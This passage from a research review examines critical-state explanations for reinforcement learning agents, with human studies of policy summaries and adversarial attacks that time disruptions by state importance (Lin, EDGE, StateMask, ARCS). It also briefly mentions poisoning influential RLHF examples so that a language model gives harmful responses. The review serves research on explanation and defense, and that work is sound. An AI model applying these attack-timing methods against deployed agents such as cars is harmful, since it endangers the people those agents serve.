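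They also looked at what happened to the margins just before an agent lost its ship in Beamrider. They used two agents, one trained with an algorithm called APE-X, which learns action values, and the other with A3C, which learns action probabilities. The table shows the average margins over 100 episodes:

| Tolerated loss | Agent | Margin one step before destruction | Average margin in all episodes |
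| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | APE-X | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | A3C | 0.53 | 3.09 |
| 1.0 | APE-X | 2.00 | 4.72 |
| 1.0 | A3C | 2.48 | 9.20 |

For the A3C agent, the 5% of moments with the smallest safety margins contained 47% of its losses. Grushin and colleagues conclude that supervising only 5% of decisions could prevent almost half of the losses. A random 5% of moments would have contained about 5% of the losses, so the proxy is informative. But for the APE-X agent, the 5% of moments with the smallest margins contained only 22% of the losses, and even for A3C, more than half of the losses fell outside the supervised moments.

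Both figures come from counting how often the proxy score just before destruction was among the highest 5%. A safety margin never grows as the proxy score rises, so converting scores into margins cannot move a dangerous moment up the ranking. The conversion makes the warning easier to interpret, but a supervisor would need a better proxy to catch more losses.

The experiment also didn't test supervision, since nobody took control of the agent. The count uses the score just before the ship was destroyed, when it may already have been too late to save it.

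## Do critical-state summaries help people understand an agent?

A ranking that does well in a fidelity test picks out moments when an agent's actions affect its reward, but a person who watches those moments may still not understand the agent. Researchers test whether people do by showing them a policy summary and then asking a question with a correct answer, such as which of two agents plays better.

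### Choosing the better agent

Amir and Amir used three Ms. Pac-Man agents trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 episodes. The agents averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points. Participants watched summaries of two agents at a time, without seeing the score, and chose the one they would want to play on their behalf. They earned ten cents for each correct choice.

In the first experiment, 40 people judged the agents from random clips, from the first clips of the agent's play, and from HIGHLIGHTS clips, which show states with large value gaps. The odds of a correct choice with HIGHLIGHTS were 2.4 times as high as with random clips and 12 times as high as with the first clips. For example, if people chose correctly 60% of the time with random clips, they would do so about 78% of the time with HIGHLIGHTS. The first clips were especially misleading when people compared the weakest agent with the strongest,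 probably because the strongest took more risks early in the game and seemed about to die.

The advantage over random clips was statistically significant (unlikely to be due to chance) only when people compared the 400-episode agent with the 2,000-episode one. Amir and Amir suggest that the two weaker agents are hard to distinguish with any summary, while the weakest and strongest differ so much that random clips are enough to tell them apart.

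A second experiment with 48 people added HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, the version that avoids near-duplicate clips. The odds of a correct choice were 3.1 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with random clips, and 5.2 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV also helped people tell the two weaker agents apart. Many of them explained their choice by citing a single clip, in which a ghost caught the weakest agent.

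### Deciding when to take control

Huang and colleagues studied a different decision, whether to step in while an agent is running. Their first experiment used the game Pong and had 72 participants. They put together five sets of critical states by hand, rather than taking them from a trained agent, so that each set contained at most one error. One set was correct, one left out a critical state, two included a state that wasn't critical, and one showed the agent making the wrong move. Five groups each saw one set, while a sixth saw no states and learned only that the agent won 95% of the time. All participants then looked at six game situations and said whether they would take control.

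People reacted strongly to the wrong move: they trusted the agent less, were less willing to use it and took control more often. But leaving out a critical state did not significantly lower their trust, and there was only weak evidence that it made them take control more. This is a problem for Huang and colleagues' argument that a user should step in when she considers a state critical and the agent does not, because she first has to notice that the state is missing. With about 12 people in each group, though, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

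People also intervened unnecessarily. Almost half of those who saw the correct set took control in a critical situation, even though they had just watched the agent handle a similar one.

The main study used two trained driving policies and 60 people. The better policy crashed once every 700 time steps and the worse one once every 640. One group saw each policy's critical states, another watched a one-minute drive and a third saw random states. Only the group that saw critical states was significantly more inclined to take control from the worse policy than from the better one.

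That group was also less inclined than the others to take control from either policy. This is good only when the car can cope, and the worse policy failed in at least two of the seven critical situations in the questionnaire. The statistical test combined all seven, so we can't tell from it whether people would have stepped in when they needed to. They were also answering questions about pictures, not controlling a car.

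*"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator* (Menkes, Hallak and Amir, 2025) tested more directly whether people could find an agent's weak spot. The simulated car drove well in three lanes of a highway, but in the leftmost lane it followed a crude policy built around one action, either speeding up or slowing down. After watching a summary of five episodes, participants saw ten pairs of paused scenes and chose the scene in each pair where they would take over. Five of the pairs had a correct answer.

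Menkes and colleagues scored each possible summary by training a simple model on it and measuring how well the model predicted the agent's actions in other episodes. Among 160 participants, those who watched a high-scoring summary made better choices than those who watched a low-scoring one (p = 0.02). No group watched critical-state clips or random ones, so the study doesn't show whether this score is a better way to choose summaries than a value gap.

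### Important states and saliency maps

The agents in Amir and Amir's study used seven hand-made features. Huber, Weitz and colleagues repeated the comparison in *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior* (2020) with neural networks that played the Atari version from the screen image. One agent received the normal reward, one was rewarded only for eating power pills, and one received an extra penalty when a ghost caught it.

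Huber and colleagues divided 134 people into four groups, which saw either HIGHLIGHTS-DIV or random clips, with or without saliency maps. Participants chose the better agent in each of three pairs. They also picked the objects that mattered most to each agent's strategy, gaining points for correct objects and losing points for wrong ones.

| | Random clips | Random clips with maps | HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | HIGHLIGHTS-DIV with maps |
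| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Better agent chosen, out of 3 | 1.63 | 1.95 | 2.10 | 2.13 |
| Score for picking objects | 1.50 | 0.73 | 2.50 | 2.55 |

Guessing would pick the better agent 1.5 times out of three on average, so people who saw only random clips did little better than chance. Showing important states significantly improved the object scores both with and without maps, but it significantly improved the choice of agent only without maps.

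The saliency maps did not significantly improve either result. The most encouraging sign was in people's written descriptions of the agents' strategies, which scored 1.50 with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV alone and 2.13 with maps added, but this difference could well be due to chance (p = 0.088).

Most participants seem to have made little use of the maps, since fewer than a third of their explanations mentioned them. Some found the highlighting hard to follow in a moving video, and others misread it. In pilot studies, some people thought an agent was good if its attention was spread widely, because it seemed to be considering more information, when in fact it had not yet learned where to look.

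Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, replaced the maps with bar charts, which are easier to read. Their agents learned a separate action value for each kind of reward, such as driving fast or keeping to the right-hand lane, and the charts showed these values. Participants had to say which of two rewards an agent gave more weight to. The study had 127 participants for a highway simulation and 159 for Pac-Man.

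The bar charts helped in both environments, though Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the charts may have suited the task too well, since they come close to displaying the answer. HIGHLIGHTS clips beat randomly sampled ones in Pac-Man but made no significant difference on the highway. Septon and colleagues suggest that the highway allows too little variety in behavior for the choice of clips to matter. Ordinary driving may also be enough to show that a car tends to go fast or stay on the right.

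### What is lost without routine behavior?

Menkes and colleagues give a good argument for leaving routine behavior out of summaries. If a self-driving car sometimes changes lanes for no reason on an empty road, this doesn't affect the passenger's safety or the length of the trip, so a person deciding when to take over doesn't need to see it. The results for random clips support this argument, since these clips mostly show common situations and people generally learned less from them.

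A summary of critical states can mislead viewers about how often events happen. Suppose one car brakes too late for a pedestrian in 2 of 50 trips and another does so in 20 of 50. A summary that removes near-duplicates might include one such clip for each car, and a viewer couldn't tell that the second car brakes too late ten times as often. Amir and Amir warn that people may give single events too much or too little weight unless the summary also conveys how likely those events are. Menkes and colleagues saw something similar in a pilot study, where people tended to match a summary containing collisions with an agent that collided, regardless of the agent's speed and lane changes.

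A summary based on the agent's own values also leaves out states that the agent wrongly rates as unimportant. These may be the states a supervisor most needs to know about, and Huang and colleagues' Pong study suggests that people are not good at noticing what is missing. Amir and Amir propose combining the importance scores of several agents, so that a weak agent's summary does not depend only on its own scores.

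Testing an explanation also requires routine behavior. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) asked 13 graduate students to identify what triggered a fault in a simulated car. The car drove normally until it was in the second lane with another car directly below it on the screen, and then it started trying to hit other cars.

Five of the students had 40 HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips, sorted by importance. The other eight used ASQ-IT, a system that lets a person describe a situation through drop-down menus and then finds matching clips. For example, a user can ask for clips that start with the car in lane 1 behind another vehicle and end with it in lane 4. All the students watched two videos of the fault and suggested possible triggers, then tested their suggestions using the HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips or ASQ-IT.

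| | HIGHLIGHTS-DIV (5 people) | ASQ-IT (8 people) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact trigger among the first suggestions | 4 | 2 |
| Exact trigger as the final answer | 1 | 4 |

The HIGHLIGHTS-DIV group gave worse final answers, although its initial guesses were better. Three of its members rejected the correct trigger in favor of a more general one that was only partly right. A student needs to see the agent driving normally above a car in a different lane to rule out the idea that being above any car triggers the fault. Nothing important happens in such a clip, so a critical-state summary is unlikely to include it. Students complained that they couldn't find clips to disprove their ideas, and that the algorithm often showed the moments near a crash without the trigger that led to it.

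The study is too small to measure how much better ASQ-IT is, and the paper's first author conducted all the interviews. But the difficulty follows from how HIGHLIGHTS chooses its clips, so it is likely to recur with other faults whose triggers look harmless.

Menkes and colleagues' result doesn't support leaving out routine behavior either, despite their argument about the empty road. Their score measures how well a summary predicts the agent's actions in all the states of other episodes. Many of those states are routine, so a summary that left out routine behavior would tend to score badly.

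### Preference and understanding

Cheng and colleagues surveyed 41 people for their StateMask paper, 29% of whom were experts in explaining reinforcement learning agents or had published on the subject. Participants watched videos of Kick-And-Defend, a simulated penalty shootout, with critical steps highlighted by StateMask, EDGE, Value-max or LazyMDP. They then chose the explanation that "best matched their intuition"; the survey had no task with a correct answer. StateMask won 71% of the votes (about 29 people) when the agent was nearly optimal and 59% (about 24) when it was weaker.

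Cheng and colleagues conclude that StateMask is better than the other methods at helping people understand an agent's policy. Their survey doesn't support this, because people can agree with an explanation without learning anything from it. Most viewers already know that the shot matters in a penalty shootout, so a method that highlighted the shot in every video might do well in the survey without examining the agent.

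A correct explanation can also look wrong. If a flawed driving policy treats an empty crosswalk as critical, for example, the explanation will highlight it. This matters most for weak agents, whose behavior is more likely to be surprising. The survey could have measured understanding by pausing the video and asking people to predict the agent's next move.

In *SySLLM*, Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) measured both preference and understanding. They recorded in text what the agent observed and did over 50 episodes, then had a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, summarize the agent's behavior. They compared these summaries with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV videos in a small grid world where the agent must unlock a door. After some participants were excluded, the results covered 192 people.

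Participants first watched two minutes of an agent's play and then rated both kinds of summary. The written one scored higher on every question, and 75.5% of people thought it was better for understanding the agent's overall behavior. In a second task, each person received only one kind of summary and had to match it to one of three short videos of different agents. People did better than guessing with either kind, and their accuracy didn't differ significantly between the two for any of the three agents. However, for an agent that could see only nearby squares, people who read the written summary were significantly more confident.

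Some participants liked the written summaries because they explained why the agent acted as it did. But the language model saw only a record of the agent's behavior, not its policy network, so any reasons it gave were guesses. Six graduate students who work on reinforcement learning checked summaries of six agents. On average, the summaries covered about 81% of the points in the students' own descriptions, and the students confirmed about 82% of the points in the summaries, counting partial matches as half. They all rejected, for example, the claim that an agent frequently checked for walls.

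People's ratings also failed to follow their performance in several of the other studies:

| Comparison | Performance | Ratings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HIGHLIGHTS and random clips, second experiment (Amir and Amir) | Better with HIGHLIGHTS | No difference in confidence |
| Critical states of a better and a worse driver (Huang and colleagues) | More inclined to take control from the worse driver | Trusted the better driver more, but not significantly |
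| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV and random clips, picking objects (Huber and colleagues) | Better with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | More satisfied with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV and random clips, choosing an agent (Huber and colleagues) | Better with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | No significant difference in satisfaction |
| Bar charts and HIGHLIGHTS videos (Septon and colleagues) | Better with bar charts | No higher confidence or satisfaction |
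| Written summaries and HIGHLIGHTS-DIV videos (Admoni and colleagues) | No significant difference | Strong preference for written summaries |

Satisfaction and performance clearly improved together only in Huber and colleagues' object task. Amir and Amir suggest that the mismatch in their own results arose because people who watch a short summary don't know what it has left out, so they may feel they have seen enough when they haven't.

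## How do attackers use the same rankings?

An attacker who can interfere with an agent only a few times needs to know when interference will do the most harm. In 2017, Lin and colleagues proposed attacking when the agent strongly prefers its top action to its least preferred one. A year later, Amir and Amir's HIGHLIGHTS used almost the same gap to choose clips that explain an agent to people. The main difference is that HIGHLIGHTS measures the gap in action values rather than probabilities.

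### The timing rule

Lin and colleagues' attacker strikes in state s if

$$\max_a\pi(a|s)-\min_a\pi(a|s)\ge\beta$$

where the threshold β controls how often attacks happen. If the agent has action values instead of probabilities, they first convert each value into a probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/T). The lower the temperature T, the more strongly the probabilities favor the highest values. At each chosen step, the attacker adds a small perturbation to the observation so that the agent takes its least preferred action.

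The rule is a shortcut for the full problem that Lin and colleagues write down, which is to minimize the agent's expected return with a limited number of attacks. They consider this problem too difficult to solve directly because an episode of L steps has 2^L possible sets of steps to attack, and each attacked step needs its own perturbation. They limit the number of attacks because an agent is more likely to detect frequent changes to its input.

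An attacker who ranks states by the gap in probabilities can pick the wrong one. In the earlier table of invented states, state B had action values of 10, 0, 0 and 0, and state C had 10, 10, 10 and −10. The worst action is worth 10 less than the best in B and 20 less in C, so C is the better target for an attacker who can make the agent choose its worst action. But at T = 1, B scores 1.00 and C only 0.33, because the three good actions in C share the probability. At T = 20, B scores 0.14 and C scores 0.19, so C ranks first.

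### Forcing random actions at critical steps

Guo and colleagues replaced the agent's actions instead of disturbing its observations. They chose the moments with EDGE, their model of recorded episodes:

1. Collect 2,000 episodes that the agent won, and use EDGE to score their time steps.
2. Choose the 30 steps that are most important across all these episodes.
3. Play new games in which the agent has to act at random at those 30 steps.

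They ran the same attack with rankings from four other methods, playing 500 games each time. The table shows the change in the agent's win rate in percentage points:

| Source of the ranking | Pong | You-Shall-Not-Pass | Kick-And-Defend |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EDGE | −65.47 | −35.13 | −43.47 |
| Attention network | −25.27 | −33.93 | −41.20 |
| Saliency scores | −30.33 | −29.33 | −37.87 |
| Rationale Net | −29.20 | −30.00 | −7.13 |
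| RUDDER | −19.93 | −32.53 | −21.80 |

This attack follows a fixed timetable, so the attacker doesn't need to watch the game. A timetable can work because, as Guo and colleagues observe, an agent's games usually start from similar states and follow the same policy.

In Pong, EDGE's ranking did more than twice as much damage as any other. In You-Shall-Not-Pass, the results for all five rankings differed by less than six points, and the attention network's results alone had a standard deviation of 5.77 points across three runs. Perhaps 30 random actions at almost any time are enough to make a running robot fall. An attack at 30 randomly chosen steps would have tested this, but Guo and colleagues' comparison doesn't include one.

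Cheng and colleagues used the same kind of attack to test StateMask, which learns where random actions leave the return unchanged. They attacked 10% of the time steps in 500 games and compared StateMask with EDGE and two value-based methods. These are the changes in win rate, again in percentage points:

| Game | EDGE | Value-max | LazyMDP | StateMask |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pong | −63.04 | −0.40 | −36.17 | −84.90 |
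| You-Shall-Not-Pass | −2.64 | −14.80 | −28.87 | −35.93 |
| Connect 4 | −33.33 | −26.30 | −22.57 | −35.37 |
| DouDizhu | −0.25 | −18.60 | −25.20 | −29.94 |
| StarCraft II | −70.00 | −77.33 | −72.00 | −83.00 |

StateMask did the most damage in all five games. The Pong agent won about 91% of its rounds before the attack and about 6% after it, a drop of 84.90 points. In the board game Breakthrough, StateMask lowered the win rate by 88.73 points, while no other method lowered it by more than 18.90. But StateMask's lead over EDGE in Connect 4 was only two points, and in StarCraft II the standard deviations, between 6 and 14 points, were about as large as the differences between methods.

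In Pong, at least, the damage from random actions depends heavily on their timing. The Value-max result is an accidental control, because Value-max tends to pick moments when the point is already decided. Random actions at those moments barely affected the agent's results, while the same share of random actions at the moments StateMask picked made it lose nearly every round.

Timing matters less when the attacker can attack more steps. When Cheng and colleagues attacked 30% of the steps, all four methods lowered the win rate in StarCraft II by 97 points. In You-Shall-Not-Pass, StateMask and both value-based methods lowered it by about 62 points. The agents had probably stopped winning almost entirely, so a better ranking could not do much more damage. In Kick-And-Defend, Value-max lowered the win rate slightly more than StateMask did, by 74.30 points compared with 74.10.

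### Two different results for EDGE

EDGE did much less damage in You-Shall-Not-Pass when Cheng and colleagues tested it than when Guo and colleagues did. The two papers have three authors in common, and Cheng and colleagues used EDGE's published code, so unfamiliarity with the method is an unlikely explanation. The table compares the changes in win rate:

| Game | Guo and colleagues, 30 steps | Cheng and colleagues, 10% | 20% | 30% |
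| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pong | −65.47 | −63.04 | −65.73 | −71.07 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | −35.13 | −2.64 | −6.87 | −11.68 |
| Kick-And-Defend | −43.47 | −10.46 | −28.51 | −37.25 |

The number of attacked steps doesn't explain the gap. Guo and colleagues padded their episodes to 200 steps, so 30 attacked steps are 15% of the padded length. Cheng and colleagues attacked up to 30% of steps and still saw a drop of less than 12 points in You-Shall-Not-Pass. Both teams attacked the runner, which they downloaded from the same public collection.

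The results may differ because the two teams' versions of EDGE chose different steps. EDGE's shared ranking consists of step numbers, and a number near the end of the padded length may fall after a short game has finished, when a random action has no effect. The runners may instead have faced different opponents, since the collection offers several versions of at least some players. The good agreement in Pong, which has no opponent from that collection, fits the second explanation but doesn't establish it. Until someone repeats both experiments with the same players, EDGE's figures for the two robot games are poor evidence of how well its ranking guides an attack.

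### Exploiting critical states without touching the victim

*Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker that is another agent in the victim's environment, such as the opponent in a sumo match between two simulated robots. The attacker can influence the victim only through its own moves. It can't replace the victim's actions or directly change its observations.

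The ARCS method starts by designing a reward for the attacker. The language model GPT-4o writes four possible reward functions, and an attacker trains briefly with each one. GPT-4o then reviews the results, picks the best function and uses it as the basis for four new ones. The process takes four rounds. For sumo, the final reward included credit for staying upright, controlling the ring and unbalancing the opponent.

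ARCS then looks for the victim's critical states by turning StateMask's objective around. It trains a mask m to replace the victim's actions where this does the most harm:

$$\min_m J(\pi_m)\quad\text{subject to}\quad C_2\le N\le C_1$$

J(π_m) is the victim's expected return when the mask replaces some of its actions, and N is the number of states where it does so. The critical states are the ones where the mask replaces the action, whereas in StateMask they are the ones where it doesn't. Without the upper limit C₁, the mask could minimize the return by replacing nearly every action, and we would learn nothing about timing. During training, a penalty pushes N back whenever it leaves the permitted range.

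This objective suits an attacker better than StateMask's. In the earlier example with two keys, StateMask may protect only one pickup. A mask optimized to make the victim fail, if it can replace two actions, should replace both pickups and so show the attacker both steps. It should also avoid states where the victim is making a mistake, since a random action there would help the victim.

Finally, ARCS trains the attacker further with an extra reward for influencing the victim in these states:

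$$R_{\text{total}}=R+\lambda\,(\Delta A-\Delta O)\,(1-k)$$

R is the reward from the first stage, and λ sets the weight of the extra term. ΔA estimates how much the attacker's move changes the victim's next action, and ΔO estimates how much it changes what the victim sees. ARCS estimates both with models of the victim that it trains on recorded play. k is 0 in critical states and 1 elsewhere, so the attacker gains the extra reward only in critical states. The extra reward is largest when a small change in what the victim sees causes a large change in what it does.

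Jiang and colleagues tested the mask and the attacker separately. To test the mask, they forced random actions at the critical states and compared the victim's failure rate with the rate after the same number of random actions at randomly chosen states. To test the attacker, they measured how often it succeeded before and after the extra training.

| Environment | Victim's failure rate: no replacement | Random states | Critical states | Attacker's success: before | After |
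| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sumo-Human | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Kick-and-Defend | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Highway merge | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Highway exit | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Highway cut-in | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.54 |

Random actions raised the failure rate by 0.23 to 0.35 at critical states, but by only 0.03 to 0.06 at random states. The EDGE and StateMask attacks lacked this control. The difference is strong evidence that a mask can find moments when random actions do unusual harm. It also counts against the idea that random actions at almost any states would be enough for an attack in You-Shall-Not-Pass, although the victim and the number of replaced actions may have differed between the experiments.

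Knowing these states helped the attacker much less, raising its success rate by only 0.03 to 0.07. The attacker can't make the victim act at random, so it has to provoke a bad action by moving its own body or car. Some of this small gain may also come from extra training rather than from the critical states, because Jiang and colleagues compared each attacker with its own earlier version, not with one given the same amount of extra training on randomly chosen states. The rewards written by GPT-4o raised the success rate more, by 0.06 to 0.18 over the better of two earlier methods.

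### What access does each attack assume?

An attacker needs one kind of access to find the critical moments and often another to exploit them.

| Attack | To find the moments | To strike |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lin and colleagues | The agent's action probabilities or action values | Alter what the agent sees |
| EDGE | Recorded states, actions and rewards | Replace the agent's actions |
| StateMask | The agent's observations, its policy's answers to queries, and an environment for training | Replace the agent's actions |
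| ARCS | Both players' observations, and control of the victim's actions while training the mask | Play against the agent |

Replacing actions is the most powerful of these abilities. Someone who controls a car's steering and brakes can crash it without an explanation method, and has no reason to choose random actions when more harmful ones are available. Such an attacker needs good timing mainly to avoid detection or to succeed with only brief control. The EDGE and StateMask results therefore show how much damage random actions would do at certain moments, but not how easily an outsider could make the agent take them.

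Forcing an agent's actions isn't obviously more realistic than perturbing its observations, though Guo and colleagues present their attack as an alternative to such "physically unrealistic perturbations". An attacker who perturbs observations has to intercept the input and calculate a change that will mislead the network, while one who replaces actions has to get between the network and the controls. Jiang and colleagues object to assuming either kind of access, since an outsider usually has neither to a commercial game server or a self-driving car.

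ARCS avoids both during the attack, but not during preparation. Jiang and colleagues describe an attacker who can't modify the victim's actions and knows nothing about its network. But they train their mask by replacing the victim's actions with random ones and measuring the loss. An attacker could do this with a private copy of the victim in a simulator. This is realistic for an agent that comes with a game anyone can buy, but much less so for one that runs only on its owner's computers.

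### Developers who attack their own agents

Developers already have all of this access and can use it to find faults before anyone else does. *xSRL* (Shefin, Le and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for this purpose. The tool summarizes an agent's behavior as a graph, in which each node is a group of similar states and each arrow is an action leading to another group. Each node shows estimates of the reward the agent can still expect and of its risk of breaking a safety rule, for example by hitting a wall.

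The developer uses the tool as follows:

1. Record 500 episodes and build the graph.
2. Mark a state as safety-critical if the agent's policy chooses an action there whose estimated risk is above a threshold.
3. Run another 500 episodes, and force harmful actions in some or all of the marked states. A separate policy, trained to cause safety violations, chooses these actions.
4. Build a second graph from the attacked episodes and compare it with the first.

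Shefin and colleagues tested this in a navigation task where the agent had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. Attacking half of the time in the marked states reduced the agent's safety, measured as the proportion of the maximum episode length during which it acted safely, by about 72%. They then added a safety policy that takes over when the estimated risk is too high, and repeated the attack to check that the patched agent withstood it better.

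Shefin and colleagues define a critical state by how risky the chosen action is, whereas most of this report asks whether another action would be safer. Under their definition, a state where a collision is already unavoidable counts as safety-critical, even though an attack there would change nothing. They varied the attack rate and compared patched agents with the original, but this doesn't show whether attacks in the marked states do more harm than equally many attacks elsewhere. Most of the damage may have come from how harmful the actions were, rather than from the states in which they were taken.

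The graphs were also less accurate under attack, which is when a developer needs them most. For the unpatched agent, the action shown in the graph matched the real one 63.4% of the time in normal play and 42.8% when half the actions in the marked states came from the attacker.

In a study with 270 participants, people answered questions about what an attacked, unpatched agent would do and why. They answered correctly 60.37% of the time whether they saw the full xSRL graph or a similar graph without the reward and risk estimates. The estimates gave a small advantage only for patched agents, 77.4% against 73.7%. The participants were students and online volunteers, so developers who know the agent might benefit more from the estimates.

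### Should explanations be public?

In their survey, Cheng and colleagues warn that better explanations can make agents more vulnerable, because attacks do more damage when a high-fidelity method guides them. They advise researchers to consider security before giving the public access to explanation systems, especially for safety-critical or competitive uses. They also describe a similar danger in training language models from human feedback. One group of researchers ranked training examples by their influence on the model, then made the model give harmful responses by corrupting a small share of the most influential ones.

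The link between fidelity and damage is expected, because a fidelity test is itself a small attack that uses random actions. It matters more whether keeping an explanation private would stop an attacker.

Attackers can often compute their own rankings. If a game's matches were public, a spectator could collect the recordings that EDGE needs. Anyone who can query the agent and simulate its environment can train a state mask. Guo et al. and Cheng et al. have both published their code.

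Attackers can also do without explanation methods. In *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020) criticize Lin and colleagues' rule for considering only the current step and for needing to attack about a quarter of all steps. Their own attacker trains a model to predict the next state from the current state and action, then uses it to simulate every possible sequence of actions over the next few steps. With six actions and two steps, there are 36 sequences. If one of them leads to a state far enough from where the agent would otherwise have ended up, the attacker perturbs the agent's observations to make it take those actions; otherwise the attacker waits.

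In a car-racing simulator, Sun and colleagues measured this difference by the car's distance from the center of the road. At step 36 of one drive, no sequence would have taken the car far enough off course. At step 64, the attacker found one that would do serious damage by step 67. The method had to attack one step in the racing simulator and two in Pong and Breakout. But the attacker has to choose a suitable measure of danger for each task, because predictions of the reward became inaccurate over longer periods.

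Sun and colleagues' other attack avoids this by training a second agent to decide when to strike and which action to induce. It needed fewer than five attacked steps in four simulated robot tasks. Yu, Chen and Lin (2023), in *Learning key steps to attack deep reinforcement learning agents*, also argue for learning which steps to attack rather than relying on hand-designed rules.

Computing a ranking can take a lot of training. To train EDGE, Guo and colleagues used 21,500 episodes of Pong and 31,900 of You-Shall-Not-Pass. Cheng and colleagues trained their masks for 20,000 steps in Pong, 20 million in You-Shall-Not-Pass and 80 million in StarCraft II. This is manageable in a simulator, but a physical robot that made ten decisions a second would need about 23 days of nonstop play to complete 20 million steps, much of it while acting at random. A published ranking would save an attacker that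 work. Publishing value gaps can reveal even more, because an outsider may have no other way to see the agent's value estimates.

Withholding explanations also has a drawback, since defenders can use them too. Guo and colleagues studied a runner in You-Shall-Not-Pass whose opponent had learned to make it fall by dropping to the ground in front of it. EDGE highlighted these moments in the games the runner lost. When Guo and colleagues hid the opponent from the runner at those moments, the runner's win rate rose by 35.30 points. Doing the same with rankings from the other four methods raised it by 8.54 to 25.42 points.

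The survey's warning therefore applies more to some explanations than to others. Publishing a method gives little help to an attacker who can already record or query the agent, and restricting that access would protect the agent more than withholding the method. A policy summary with a few clips shows the kinds of situations that matter, but the attacker still has to recognize them as they arise. A live importance score for an agent already in use is the riskiest thing to publish, because an attacker could use it to choose when to strike without recordings, queries or training.

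## Is the most important state also the most vulnerable one?

An importance score shows an attacker how much a wrong action would cost, but not how hard it would be to cause one. An attacker who controls the agent's actions has no need to know that. One who can only disturb the agent's observations does, because the agent may choose the same action anyway. The damage to expect from such an attack is roughly the chance of changing the action times the loss if it changes. Here are two invented states:

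| | State X | State Y |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loss if the action changes | 10 | 4 |
| Chance that an attack changes it | 10% | 80% |
| Expected damage | 1 | 3.2 |

An attacker who ranks states by importance will choose X, where the expected damage is less than a third of that at Y. X is the better target only if the chance of changing the action there is above 32%. If the attacker can set the action directly, the chance is 100% in both states, so X is the better target.

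Experiments that force an agent to act randomly measure how much it loses as a result, but not how easily an opponent could provoke such actions. Jiang and colleagues describe the states chosen by their ARCS mask as the moments when the victim is "most vulnerable to disruption", but they base that description on a test of this kind.

### Are important actions harder to change?

Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, calculated how large a disturbance an agent's action can definitely withstand. Their agent adds random noise to many copies of its observation, averages the action values over the copies, and takes the action with the highest average. Let q₁ and q₂ be the two highest averages, rescaled so that all possible values lie between 0 and 1. No disturbance smaller than

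$$r=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big[\Phi^{-1}(q_1)-\Phi^{-1}(q_2)\Big]$$

can change the action. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. If q₁ is 0.9 and q₂ is 0.1, r is 1.28σ. If q₂ is 0.88 instead, r is only 0.05σ.

In Pong, r stayed low while the ball flew toward the opponent. It rose once the opponent returned the ball, climbed quickly as the ball neared the agent's paddle, and fell sharply after the opponent missed. The agent's action was therefore most secure when it mattered most. This follows from the formula, since r grows with the gap between the best and second-best values, and that gap is itself a measure of importance.

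The match isn't exact. A state with several good actions and one disastrous one, like state C earlier, has an r of zero, but a small disturbance there would probably just move the agent from one good action to another. Also, r is only a guaranteed minimum, so an action with a small r may be hard to change.

Attackers can change important actions, as Lin and colleagues illustrate with the game Pong. If an attacker's disturbances are strong enough to change the action in almost every state, the chance of changing it is close to 100% everywhere, so ranking states by loss works well. The two rankings differ when the attacker has to keep disturbances small or the agent is hard to mislead.

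In *When to Intervene?*, Zheng and Chen (2026) study attacks on federated reinforcement learning, in which many participants train one shared policy and some may be malicious. In the game LunarLander, the policy's behavior was much easier to sway in states where it was almost undecided between actions. The median of their susceptibility measure was 1.62 in those states and 0.24 in the others.

Tampering only in the undecided states reduced the final return by 219 on average, compared with 116 for a similar share of randomly chosen states. In one of the three settings, though, tampering in random states did more damage. The undecided states would be noncritical under Huang and colleagues' entropy rule. But Zheng and Chen didn't test states with large value gaps, so their experiment doesn't show which kind of state is the better target.

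Attackers may also prefer unimportant states for stealth. *Deep-Attack over the Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that published timing rules contradict each other. Some select states where the agent strongly prefers one action, while others select states where its action values vary little, to make the attack harder to notice.

### SCRIM: the worst small error

The score that Ciftci and colleagues developed for robots that imitate an expert is called SCRIM (State Criticality Measure). It estimates how much the worst small error would raise the risk of failure at each state in a recorded demonstration:

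1. Train a policy to reproduce the expert's actions, then freeze it.
2. Train an adversary, a second network that adds a small change δ to each action. No component of δ can be larger than a bound ε.
3. Give the adversary a reward of −1 if the robot succeeds and 0 if it doesn't, so that it learns to cause failures.
4. Train a critic at the same time to estimate this reward for any state and action. A higher estimate means that failure is more likely.
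5. At each demonstration state, compare the critic's estimate for the expert's action with its estimate after the adversary's change.

The ideal score is

$$C_\epsilon(s)=\max_{|\delta_j|\le\epsilon}\bar Q(s,a_E+\delta)-\bar Q(s,a_E)$$

where a_E is the expert's action and Q̄ is the critic's estimate. Suppose the robot succeeds 90% of the time after the expert's action, but only 30% of the time after the worst small error. Ignoring discounting, Q̄ rises from −0.9 to −0.3, and the score is 0.6.

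The critic learns from episodes in which the adversary disturbs every step, so its estimates include the effect of future disturbances. This can hide an early critical state. If the adversary could ruin the task later anyway, both estimates are near zero, and an early error adds almost nothing to the estimated damage.

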